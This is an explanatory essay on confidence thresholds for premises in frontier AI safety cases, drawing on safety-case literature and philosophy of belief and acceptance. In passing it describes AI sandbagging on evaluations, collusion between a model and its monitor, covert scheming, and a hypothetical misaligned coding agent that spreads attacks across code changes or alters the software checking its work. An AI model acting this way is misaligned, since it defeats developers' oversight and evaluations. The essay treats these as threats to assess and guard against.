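# How much confidence a safety case needs before it treats a premise as settled

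## What a safety case takes as given

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and builders of high-rise housing later adopted them, and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. Every safety case takes some things as given. One published example, about AI models that might help people attack computer systems, depends on the premise that incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day.

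A safety case might take as given that attacks will be detected quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use this premise as an illustration in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, and they think a serious doubt about it would probably survive investigation. Attackers try to stay hidden, and they sometimes exploit a vulnerability for a long time before anyone finds out. A long record of quick detections would help justify the premise, although it would omit the attacks nobody noticed. A developer might still have reason to go ahead if monitoring nearly always works or if a late detection would do little damage.

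### The parts of a safety case

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites a British defence standard under which the case for a system's safety must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for one particular use and setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer writes the case, usually for a go/no-go decision such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. All of them presume that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

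The cyberattack example developed from a template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The template uses an inability argument, meaning that the model is considered safe because it lacks a capability needed to cause the harm. A developer can check this for familiar kinds of attack by giving the model hacking exercises. Developers can't write exercises for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency shutdown.

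Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to its claim about novel attacks, without an argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues had sketched such an argument the year before, though they describe its details as hypothetical throughout. Its central claim is that a developer needs at most seven days to detect a novel type of attack and take the model offline. The table shows how the parts of a safety case appear in this sketch and in the template around it.

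| Part | Its job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | States what the whole case must establish | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Claim | States one step on the way there | Detection and shutdown take at most seven days |
| Sub-claims | Jointly support the claim above them | Monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day; staff revise the safety case within five days; the model goes offline within one day |
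| Side-claim | States that a step in the argument is valid | The three activities follow one another without delay |
| Evidence | Supports a claim directly | A successful test of the emergency shutdown |
| Context | Fixes the setting in which the argument holds | The developer controls access to the model |
| Assumption | Serves as a premise without support of its own | Conventional and novel attacks together cover all cyberattacks |

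The seven-day claim adds the periods in the three sub-claims (one day, five days and one day), which leaves no time for delays between steps. If staff finished revising the case on a Friday evening and nobody began the shutdown until Monday, all three sub-claims could be true and the seven-day claim false. The side-claim rules out such delays, so the conclusion follows logically from the four claims together. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can examine each of the four.

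In another branch of the sketch, Barrett and colleagues start from the claim that no novel attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of losses in the seven days after its detection. They use this to support the claim that an AI-enabled novel attack will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over seven days.

Whether a sub-claim can be true may depend on context. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take an open-source model offline, because other people can copy and redistribute it. The one-day shutdown claim is therefore false for an open-source model, however good the emergency procedure is.

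### Supported, declared and unstated premises

A premise is any proposition from which a safety case draws a conclusion, whether or not anyone offers evidence for it. Sub-claims, side-claims and assumptions are all premises in this sense. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, state the general rule that confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence in each premise and on the validity of the inference. Premises differ in how openly a safety case presents them and in what supports them.

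Some premises have evidence behind them. The claim that the model goes offline within one day rests on a successful test of the emergency procedure. That evidence supports the claim only if the test was representative of real conditions. Barrett and colleagues add a defeater here, which is the field's term for a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Their defeater is evidence that the company would not follow the procedure under pressure. The worry is plausible because a shutdown costs the developer money, and Goemans and colleagues list the incentive against shutdown among the weak points of their own template. For one-day detection, Barrett and colleagues suggest two sources of evidence, automated analysis of chat groups on the dark web and threat reports that companies' security teams share. These sources support the premise more strongly if each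 tends to catch attacks that the other misses.

Other premises are declared assumptions. Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, gives assumptions their own symbol, an oval marked with an A. The notation's standard describes an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", a definition that *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) repeats. The Object Management Group, a standards body, likewise classes a claim as an assumption when its author deliberately declares it without evidence or argument.

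The label shows that an assumption lacks support, but not how likely it is to be false. Goemans and colleagues leave several premises unsupported. One is that conventional and novel attacks together make up all cyberattacks, which they regard as true by logic because the categories are opposites. Another is that evaluators can underestimate a model in only two main ways, either because they don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities or because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. This second premise is a claim about the world, and a third source of error would refute it.

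Even the logical premise is less secure than it looks. The template's glossary defines conventional attacks as those using techniques that are both well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as those using speculative AI capabilities for currently unknown methods. A technique that defenders have seen but do not yet understand fits neither definition.

Premises are hardest to examine when nobody has written them down. In September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, looks back on it in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. A safety case completed the year before had missed the danger. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London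 Review of Books, quotes the inquiry's diagnosis that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If the safety case had stated that assumption, a reviewer could have asked whether 30 years of flying showed that an ageing aircraft with a history of fuel leaks was still safe.

The seven-day argument has unstated premises. Barrett and colleagues note one possible objection, that their sketch considers only monetary harm. Another is that the historical losses are counted from the day of detection, whereas the seven days in the claim about detection and shutdown include the time detection takes. Applying the $1 billion figure to those seven days therefore also assumes that an attack does little damage before anyone notices it. That assumption is reasonable if detection takes a day, but not if it takes months.

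Developers' published policies can leave similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework 50% for the clarity of its assumptions, because the framework acknowledges that safety cases need many assumptions but does not spell them out. The evaluation suggests some assumptions for arguments that rely on automated monitoring of a model. The model's written reasoning may have to reflect how it reaches its answers, the testers who try to defeat the monitor must be skilled enough, and the monitor and the model must not collude.

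### Credence and expected value

People usually have some confidence in such premises without being certain of them. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, expressed as a probability from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A credence of 0.6 in one-day detection is the confidence one would have of drawing a red ball from a bag of ten in which six are red. It leaves a credence of 0.4 that monitoring will miss the deadline for at least one novel attack. Credences depend on what a person knows, so a developer and an outside reviewer can hold different ones about the same premise, and each should revise theirs when new evidence arrives.

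Deciding whether to rely on a premise requires knowing what is at stake as well as how credible the premise is. The standard way to combine the two is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a developer would gain £10 million by releasing a model if the monitoring premise is true, lose £200 million if it is false, and gain or lose nothing by holding the model back. With a credence of 0.9 in the premise, the expected value of release is 0.9 × £10 million minus 0.1 × £200 million, a loss of £11 million. If the developer would lose only £20 million when the premise is false, the same credence gives an expected gain of £7 million. The developer should therefore rely on the premise in the second case but not the first, even though it is equally confident in both. The same method works for outcomes such as lives or years of delay,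 provided that someone is willing to compare them on one scale.

### Risk and confidence in a claim about risk

A claim in a safety case may itself be about a probability, which is easy to confuse with a credence in a premise. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer must argue that the risk is lower than that, and how confident anyone should be in that argument is a separate question.

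Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to explain the difference between a forecast and confidence in it. A forecaster expects sun all day tomorrow. Past records show that one in 20 such forecasts was wrong, so if the record is a fair guide, the forecaster can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is. If the forecast were instead a 10% chance of rain, one could still ask how far to trust it. In the same way, a developer might have a credence of 0.9 that the yearly risk of a disaster is below one in ten million. The remaining 0.1 covers the possibility that the argument is mistaken and the risk is higher, perhaps far above one in ten million.

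Claiming more safety can reduce the confidence that the evidence justifies. Barrett and colleagues contrast a developer who claims that a model poses no cyber risk with one who claims only that the probability of harm above a certain size is at most a stated percentage. The first claim is stronger, but the evidence for it will usually justify less confidence. A reader who compares the two claims without considering confidence may prefer the safety case with weaker support.

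### A yes-or-no verdict from uncertain premises

A safety case ends in a decision to release or not, and it usually treats its claims as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that in their template a claim with adequate support counts as entirely true, although they expect developers to hold such claims with varying confidence. The argument therefore treats a premise that is probably true as if it were certain.

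One way to keep the doubt visible is to leave the conclusion conditional. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which every claim that depends on an assumption, directly or through other claims, remains conditional on it. The seven-day case would then conclude that the model is safe to release if monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. But a board must decide whether to release the model without knowing whether monitoring will do that. To reach an unconditional conclusion, the method also requires how confident one is in the assumption and how confident one would be in the claim if the assumption were false.

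Most safety cases include neither input for most of their premises, and no developer could supply them for every premise. Developers have to treat some premises as settled, which means reasoning from them without accounting for the possibility that they are false. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar test for the simplifications in a safety case. These may be strictly false, but the developer must show that they are "true enough" for the decision at hand. For a premise such as one-day detection, the corresponding question is how high a developer's credence must be before they may leave its possible failure out of the argument.

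## How accepting a premise differs from believing it

A developer can use a premise in a safety case without being certain of it, and sometimes without believing it. Philosophers use "acceptance" to mean using a proposition as a premise for a particular purpose, whether or not one believes it. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Michael Bratman (1992) argued that acceptance guides people's plans and actions alongside belief, and that a person can have either without the other. If that is right, a developer may properly include a premise they doubt in a safety case, and may have to avoid relying on one they believe.

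### Accepting what one does not believe

In one of Bratman's examples, someone planning a large construction project must decide whether to do it all at once or in two stages. Each subcontractor can give only a range of likely costs. To be cautious, the planner assumes that all of them will charge the top of their range, and checks whether there is enough money on that basis. If three subcontractors each estimated between £20,000 and £30,000, for instance, the planner would budget for £90,000. But if offered a bet on the actual total, the same planner would name a lower figure, perhaps £75,000.

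Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, quotes this example and two others from the essay. In one, a close friend is accused of a terrible crime, and the evidence against him is strong. Loyalty might make it reasonable to take his innocence for granted when planning a dinner party, but not when sitting on the jury. In the other, a soldier writes in a letter that he doubts he will survive the day, but plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will, because he could not plan the day otherwise.

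What these people accept depends on the context, but belief normally does not. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, remarks that it would be odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun. People can also choose what to accept, but they cannot usually choose to believe something against their evidence. What they accept may leave out some of what they believe, as the construction budget leaves out the most likely cost, and may include things they do not believe, such as the friend's innocence.

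Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition or pretence. When the planner accepts the top of the cost range, they decide how much work to commission on that basis. Supposing that costs will double just to see what would follow, or pretending to a bank that they will be low, would not determine that decision.

People accept things partly because they cannot think everything through each time they act. As Bratman (1999) explains at the start of the reprinted essay, they have limited resources and need to coordinate, both with others and with their own later selves. They therefore make partial plans in advance and fill in the details as time passes. The essay gives five kinds of reason for accepting something:

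- It simplifies one's reasoning.
- One kind of error would cost more than the opposite error.
- People need a common basis for working together.
- One has a special relationship with someone, such as friendship.
- Planning could not begin without it.

Safety cases often involve the first three. But Paglieri notes that Bratman does not regard simplification as conclusive evidence that acceptance and belief are different attitudes.

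L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction in a 1989 paper and a 1992 book, *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*. For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, and accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. Soter points out that Cohen's account covers every premise a person uses, including those the person also believes, whereas Bratman treats belief as the default background to planning and is interested in what happens when someone departs from it. Cohen's broader usage suits a safety case better, because all the premises in the document have the same role in the argument, whether or not its writers believe them.

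In *Acceptance Without Belief*, Mosterín (2002) holds that belief and acceptance are both dispositions to behave in the same way, but that belief arises automatically, much as perception does, while acceptance results from a decision. Mosterín thinks that therapy, law and science depend mainly on acceptance, and that a theory of rationality should be about acceptance rather than belief. This view is attractive in practice because we can ask people to justify a decision, whereas it makes less sense to ask them to justify something that simply happened to them.

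Accepting a premise does not require any particular degree of confidence in it. A lawyer defending a client may accept that the client is innocent, even if the evidence has convinced the lawyer otherwise. This is safe because the lawyer argues only one side and someone else reaches the verdict. But the author of a safety case who accepted premises in this way would mislead a board that took them as findings. The board, like a juror, has to ask how likely each premise is to be true.

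### Leaving out the possibility of error

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, define treating a premise as settled, which they call treating a proposition as true. A person does this when she evaluates her options by the same procedure she would use on the supposition that the proposition is true.

Their example is Renzo, who has 20 minutes to return a rented DVD. An express train costs $3 and will get him to the shop in time. Another train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of missing his stop, in which case he will also pay a $5 fine. His expected cost is $3 on the express and $4.50 on the other train, so he takes the express. In calculating this, he ignores the possibility that the fares have changed or that someone will rob him on the way.

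Suppose Renzo also considers a 1 in 10,000 chance that the ticket scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. His expected costs become $3.0003 and $4.5002. He still takes the express, as he would if he were sure the ticket would work. But he has not treated it as true that the ticket will work, because his calculation includes the possibility that it won't.

Two AI developers could differ in the same way. Suppose both release a model after arguing that monitoring will detect attacks within a day. One has estimated the effect of late detection and found it too small to change the decision, so it can show a reviewer why doubt about the premise does not matter. The other cannot, because it left late detection out of its analysis.

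Ross and Schroeder argue that nobody can calculate the effect of every doubt. They draw on Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, who represented a decision as a table with a row for each act, a column for each possible state of the world, and a cell for the consequence of each act in each state. If people could enter a consequence only when they were certain of it, every column would have to specify everything that might affect the result, including fares, delays and robberies. Savage concluded that "actually uncertain consequences" have to "play the role of sure consequences".

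The table for a safety case would grow quickly too. Twenty premises, each true or false, have 1,048,576 possible combinations. A computer could handle that many, but someone would still have to estimate how likely each combination is and how much harm it would cause. And the premises in the document are only a small part of what its authors take for granted.

People also can't always work out beforehand whether it is safe to ignore a doubt, because that reasoning would itself have to either leave out some doubts or consider all of them. Ross and Schroeder infer that people must be automatically disposed to treat some uncertain propositions as true. This disposition has to be overridden when an error would have serious consequences, as when someone hands a sandwich to a guest with a severe peanut allergy. They suggest that believing something is at least partly a matter of having this disposition,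 a view they call the reasoning disposition account of belief.

On this account, a belief is a default that high stakes can override. Ross and Schroeder say that the default gives way when the consequences of a mistake are salient, so the override depends on the person deciding noticing the stakes. That person may overlook even enormous harm, especially if it would fall on people far away or happen long after the decision.

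### Whether acceptance is a separate attitude

Some philosophers think people's beliefs and goals already explain the examples. Paglieri says the construction planner thinks it unlikely but possible that costs will reach the top of the range, and badly wants to avoid running out of money. This belief and this goal make the cautious budget reasonable, so we don't need to suppose that the planner also accepts that costs will be high. Similarly, someone who invites an accused friend to dinner but judges him impartially in court may have the same beliefs on both occasions but different aims.

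*Belief* (Weatherson 2024) also leaves little need for a separate notion of acceptance, but for a different reason. Weatherson holds that to believe something is to take it as settled, or to be willing to use it as a starting point in deliberation. Suppose two baseball fans are offered a choice between two free bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win the World Series this year. Bet B pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully knows that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees at once that B can't do worse than A and might do better. Mack wonders whether they really won in 2005, but decides that 2004 is very likely. Both choose B, but only Sully takes the 2004 result as given.

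Weatherson sets two main conditions for believing a proposition. The person would take it as given in at least one possible decision, and supposing it true would not change their answer to any question that currently interests them. A person can therefore lose a belief when they turn to a different question. Someone who uses a simple model of supply and demand to think about alcohol prices believes the model for that purpose, but should not believe it when thinking about the minimum wage, where it is too simple. Other philosophers would say that the person only ever accepts the model, but Weatherson counts many such acceptances as beliefs that depend heavily on the person's interests.

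Weatherson's disagreement with Ross and Schroeder is clearest in their example of Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. She refuses a bet in which she wins a penny if she is right and dies if she is wrong. Ross and Schroeder say that she still believes steel is stronger, because the offer gave her no evidence against it, and that she has merely overridden her default. Weatherson replies that if she still believed it, she should infer that she would gain a penny and lose nothing by taking the bet. She would like a penny, so refusing would be incoherent. Weatherson thinks it is less strange to say that she loses the belief while she considers the bet.

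MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, doubts that the role of belief is to guide individual decisions. In his example, Sam wants to cross a narrow plank to reach his lunch, and has a credence of 0.99 that he will get across. Getting lunch is worth 1 and going without is worth −1. If the plank spans a shallow ditch, falling is also worth −1, so crossing has an expected value of 0.98 and Sam should cross. If it spans a deep chasm, falling is worth −1,000 and crossing has an expected value of −9.01, so he should stay where he is. Sam believes in both cases that he will get across, so what he should do is explained by his credence and the value of each outcome rather than by that belief.

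If belief were a default for simplifying decisions, a person would need to know when to abandon it. That would require keeping track of credences and stakes, which would not save much effort. MacFarlane compares this to a parent teaching a teenager to drive. The parent gives up the wheel but must watch the road as carefully as before, ready to take over.

MacFarlane also points out that a simplification need not be a belief. Someone betting on a coin may ignore the possibility that it will land on its edge. If it does, they can fairly say that they never ruled it out and only wanted to keep the calculation simple, so they were not wrong in the way that someone with a false belief is. On MacFarlane's view, the real function of belief is to track what a person would offer or accept as a reason. People need reasons chiefly to coordinate with one another, because they can agree on a short list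 of facts far more easily than on all their degrees of confidence.

### What the dispute changes for an organisation

None of these accounts was written with safety cases in mind, and an organisation has no single set of credences, because its staff disagree. But the argument they produce is a document, so a reviewer can see which possibilities it leaves out without deciding what anybody believes. Ross and Schroeder, Weatherson and MacFarlane also agree that a person who would treat a proposition as true in an everyday decision should stop doing so when the consequences of an error would be too serious. The question of how much confidence a premise needs therefore arises whichever of them is right about belief.

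The dispute affects how a company should word its premises. "We believe that monitoring will detect attacks within a day" could mean that the staff are very confident, that they feel sure, or that they have stopped considering the alternative. A board needs to know how confident the staff are and for which decision they have set aside their remaining doubt. Stating these separately avoids the ambiguity and makes the premise easier to reopen when the decision changes.

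MacFarlane's comparison with the driving lesson is less damaging to an organisation than to a person, because an organisation can divide the work. The engineers can write the argument assuming that monitoring works, while a reviewer checks at agreed times whether the stakes have risen, as they would if a company first used a model to suggest code and later let it change live systems without approval. The engineers would not have to recalculate everything each day, but the arrangement works only if a reviewer is appointed and has the authority to stop the release.

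An engineer may believe that a part is sound and still plan as if it might fail. Suppose the engineer has inspected a valve and has a credence of 0.99 that it will work, but adds a second valve in case the first one sticks. Bratman, Ross and Schroeder, and Weatherson can all endorse the second valve, but they would explain the case differently. Bratman could say that the engineer believes the valve is sound without accepting it as a premise of the design. Ross and Schroeder could say that the stakes have overridden the engineer's default of reasoning as if the valve is sound. For Weatherson, the engineer does not believe the valve is sound while designing the backup, but may believe it again when ordering spare parts.

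Soter argues that reasoning against one's own beliefs takes effort, because people have to notice and block a belief's effect each time it would normally influence them. People who are tired or distracted are likely to slip back into relying on the belief. Even after making the right choice, an engineer who trusts the first valve may therefore neglect to test the second. Requiring the test in a maintenance schedule is more reliable than counting on the engineer to keep doubting the first valve.

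A team may also sign a premise that some of its members doubt. Suppose four people sign the statement that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. Three are 95% confident in it, and the fourth, who runs the monitoring, is 60% confident. They may have a good reason to sign, since the rest of the team needs an agreed detection time to plan a response. But the signatures hide the doubts of the person who probably knows most. The team can honestly write that it adopts the one-day figure for planning, but claiming to be confident of it would be misleading.

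A method that Barrett and colleagues proposed in 2026 could help reveal such doubts. The person making the decision writes a personal statement of what they understand, what they take on trust from others and why that trust is justified. They also record any unease about the case and look for its cause, such as an unexamined assumption or a dissenting expert whose view has disappeared from the document. If the unease survives the search, it becomes a defeater that the case must address. The method is designed for the decision-maker, but a company could also ask everyone who signs a premise to write a statement. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of whether decision-makers understand a case but have not yet tried them, so it is not yet known how well the statements work.

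### Simplifications that everyone knows are false

Some premises are useful even though nobody thinks they are true. Heil (2023), in *Knowledge and acceptance*, discusses an example from the philosopher Jie Gao. Mary has to calculate quickly how much fuel a spacecraft needs to reach the moon and return. She knows Newton's laws are strictly false, but she uses them because they are easier than general relativity and accurate enough for the purpose. Heil contrasts her with Erik, who uses Newton's laws to design a particle collider because he dislikes difficult calculations. The laws are not accurate enough for that, and Erik never checked whether they were.

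Heil proposes that one may accept a proposition for a purpose exactly when one knows that relying on it serves that purpose optimally. This condition explains why Mary's choice is reasonable even though her credence in the premise is practically zero. She instead has to be confident that the error will not affect the decision. If her fuel estimate is wrong by at most 0.1% and the spacecraft carries 5% more fuel than estimated, the simplification cannot leave it short unless something else uses up the reserve. A safety case that relies on a known falsehood should likewise state limits on the resulting error and give evidence for them.

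The limits have to cover the whole argument. Heil mentions that approximate equality does not carry over from one step to the next. If each of ten successive calculations overstates a quantity by 1%, the final figure is about 10.5% too high. Someone who checked the steps one at a time could approve all ten and miss an error twice the size of Mary's reserve.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls some useful simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". Barrett and colleagues describe these as idealisations or models that are not literally true but are "true enough" to reveal something important about a system. A map of an underground railway, for example, distorts the distances between stations, which makes the connections easier to see. Because of this, it is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to walk.

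Barrett and colleagues distinguish a felicitous falsehood from a useful assumption. People adopt a useful assumption so that they can proceed with an inquiry or decision, and it may turn out to be true. A felicitous falsehood is deliberately inaccurate, and its inaccuracy improves understanding by revealing structure that would otherwise be hard to see. It still has to be true enough for the decision it informs, because a model can make a system easier to understand while leaving out the part that causes an accident.

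They tried the method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that wants to use an AI coding agent to write software for robots that share workspaces with people. A team of four, playing the roles of experts and decision-makers, examined four possible felicitous falsehoods from an earlier safety case about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. One was that an AI's ability to act stealthily is equivalent to a human's. Another was that an AI's awareness of its situation consists of only the three components listed in the safety case.

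None of the four candidates qualified. Three lacked enough evidence and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the part of the argument that contained the fourth. Barrett and colleagues conclude that looking for felicitous falsehoods is a good way to find defeaters. The trial supports this, but because no candidate passed, it gives no example of how close to the truth a premise must be. Mary can estimate how large an error Newton's laws will give her, but nobody in the trial could estimate how much an AI's stealth differs from a human's, so the team could not tell whether the substitution was good enough.

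### Pessimistic and optimistic assumptions

Engineers often assume a load that nobody expects. The designer of a footbridge might assume that 200 people will stand on it at once, although it rarely carries more than 50. The designer has almost no confidence that exactly 200 people will ever be there, but doesn't need any, because a bridge that can hold 200 people can also hold 50.

An assumption is pessimistic if, when reality turns out milder than assumed, the system is at least as safe as the developer concluded. It is optimistic if the system may be less safe than the developer concluded when the assumption is false. For example, the premise that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day is optimistic, because an attack that goes unnoticed for a month can do more damage than the developer allowed for. A developer can adopt a pessimistic assumption with little confidence that it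 is true, but needs much more confidence in an optimistic one when a failure would be serious.

Most pessimistic assumptions also include an optimistic one. The assumption of 200 people would also be false if 300 people crowded onto the bridge to watch a boat race. The safety of the design therefore depends on the load never exceeding 200 people, and the designer should be very confident of that. Writing the premise as an upper limit instead of a prediction helps a reviewer see what would make it fail.

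Whether an assumption is pessimistic can also depend on the question. An engineer who overestimates the weight of a roof is being cautious when checking whether the walls can support it. The same estimate is optimistic when the engineer checks whether a storm could lift the roof off, because a heavier roof is harder to lift. A reviewer should therefore check whether each assumption is pessimistic in each part of the argument that uses it, even when it is labelled conservative.

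Safety cases for AI can mix the two kinds of premise in a single description of the threat. Barrett and colleagues had the RobotCorp team assume that the coding agent is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims the company does not share. The team also assumed that the agent writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an attack across many separate changes. RobotCorp would need little confidence in these assumptions, because a weaker or better-behaved agent should be easier to control. But the team also assumed that the agent cannot alter the software that checks its code, or the record that links each change to an approved request. RobotCorp would need strong evidence for this, because if it is false, the agent could interfere with the checks meant to catch it.

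Pessimistic assumptions can also do harm. The construction planner who budgets for the highest price may split a project that could have been finished in one go, and pay more as a result. In medicine, pessimism may reduce safety, because an assumption that is cautious about using a system can understate the risks of doing without it. If a hospital rejects a diagnostic system because its staff assumed an error rate far above the likely one, patients may continue to receive less accurate diagnoses.

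## The confidence one premise needs for one decision

How confident a person should be before relying on a premise depends on the harm a mistake could do. Ross and Schroeder illustrate this with two versions of a story. Hannah makes three sandwiches and tells Sarah that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna in the middle and the almond butter on the right. In the first version, Sarah's friend Almira, who has no allergies, asks for almond butter, and Sarah offers her the sandwich on the right. In the second, the guest is Sarah's nephew Algernon, whose peanut allergy is so severe that eating the peanut butter sandwich would kill him. He would slightly prefer almond butter to tuna. Sarah can recognise the tuna by looking but can't tell the other two apart, so she gives him the tuna.

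Sarah has the same evidence whether Almira or Algernon is visiting. If Hannah mixes up the sandwiches once in every hundred lunches, Sarah's credence that the almond butter is on the right should be 0.99 in both cases. That is far too low for Algernon but plenty for Almira, who would at worst get a sandwich she didn't ask for.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be a person's credence in a premise. Suppose that acting on the premise turns out better than the best alternative by an amount g if the premise is true, and worse by an amount L if it is false. The expected advantage of acting on the premise is then:

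p × g − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × L. Adding p × L to both sides gives p × (L + g) > L, and so:

p > L / (L + g)

The fraction on the right is the confidence threshold. When the credence equals it, acting on the premise and taking the alternative are equally good. Weatherson (2024), in *Interests*, writes the same condition in terms of odds, as p / (1 − p) > L / g. If a premise is 99 times as likely to be true as false, it is worth acting on as long as the possible loss is less than 99 times the possible gain.

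Suppose Almira would enjoy almond butter more than tuna by 2 units, and peanut butter less than tuna by 1 unit. The confidence threshold for offering her the sandwich on the right is then 1/3. For Algernon, suppose the small pleasure of almond butter is worth 1 unit and his death is a loss of 999,999 units. The threshold is then 0.999999, which allows a doubt of one in a million, and Sarah's doubt is 10,000 times that.

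| Loss if false : gain if true | Credence needed | Largest tolerable doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.667 | 1 in 3 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 : 1 | 0.952 | 1 in 21 |
| 99 : 1 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| 999 : 1 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 999,999 : 1 | 0.999999 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The developer in the earlier example needed a credence of 0.952 when it stood to gain £10 million or lose £200 million, but only 0.667 when the possible loss was £20 million.

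The formula works only if the decision does not affect whether the premise is true. For example, an open release might attract attackers who are better at hiding, which would make monitoring more likely to fail than after a restricted release. The developer would then have to calculate the expected value of each option using a separate credence in the premise.

### Why the ratio matters and the total does not

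Doubling both L and g does not change the threshold. Someone who could gain £10 or lose £200 needs the same credence, 0.952, as the developer who could gain £10 million or lose £200 million.

This conflicts with the common idea that people need more confidence whenever more is at stake. Wheeler (2014) argues against that idea in *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief*, using the example of a farmer who might give his pigs a flu vaccine but refuse to give it to his children, even if it is less likely to kill a child than a pig. He seems to need more confidence for his children because more is at stake. But suppose that a strain of E. coli infects a third of pigs and a third of children, and that an antibiotic kills 1 in 15 of the pigs or children who take it. Pigs nearly always recover without treatment, while children rarely survive. The farmer would now treat his children and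 not his pigs. If the antibiotic always cures the infection, treating 15 children kills one and saves about five, whereas treating 15 pigs kills one and saves almost none. More is still at stake for the children, but the farmer is readier to act as if the drug is safe for them because they have more to gain.

The same credence can also be enough for one decision and too little for another. Wheeler compares a lottery ticket that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $990 with a table leg whose length has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling outside its measured range. If a tidier wallet is worth one cent to the ticket's owner, throwing the ticket away before the draw risks a loss 99,000 times as large as the gain, and a credence of 0.999 that the ticket will lose is not enough to justify that. A carpenter with the same credence in the measurement can go ahead and build the table, since the worst likely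 result is a wobbly table and an unhappy customer.

In practice, high stakes often do call for more confidence, because L and g measure value, not money. Weatherson (2011), in *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism*, explains that each extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. Doubling the sums in a gamble therefore tends to increase the harm of losing by more than the benefit of winning. A company that could survive a £200 million loss might go bankrupt if it lost £400 million, and doubling the possible profit from £10 million to £20 million would not make up for that.

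When g is zero, the threshold is 1, so any doubt is too much, however little is at stake. Weatherson's Red-Blue game is an example. The player sees one sentence in red and another in blue, picks a colour, and says whether the sentence in that colour is true. She wins $50 if she is right and nothing otherwise. Anisa sees "Two plus two equals four" in red and "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415" in blue. She remembers the date from a reliable history book, so she picks blue, says "true" and wins. Weatherson thinks her choice was irrational, because picking red would have won the same $50 without depending on her memory or the book. She took a small risk for no extra reward.

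A gain only slightly above zero has nearly the same effect. Weatherson imagines another player, Darja, who can win $50 by giving the date of Franz Ferdinand's assassination and may look it up first. If looking it up takes effort she values at five cents, answering from memory gains her five cents when she is right and loses her $49.95 when she is wrong. She needs a credence of 0.999 to answer from memory, even though the stakes are low.

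The formula misses some doubts. Standard probability theory gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, so if the blue sentence said that 13 times 17 is 221, the two colours would have equal expected value. Weatherson thinks Anisa should still pick red. People make mistakes in multiplication, and engineers make mistakes in longer calculations. A team that relies on a calculation should therefore estimate the chance that it contains a mistake.

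### Choosing between three kinds of release

Most decisions involve more than two options. Suppose a developer can release a model openly, release it only to vetted customers, or hold it back. The value of each option depends on a premise, such as the claim that monitoring will catch misuse in time.

| Option | Value if the premise is true | Value if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 10 | −1,000 |
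| Restricted release | 8 | −50 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 |

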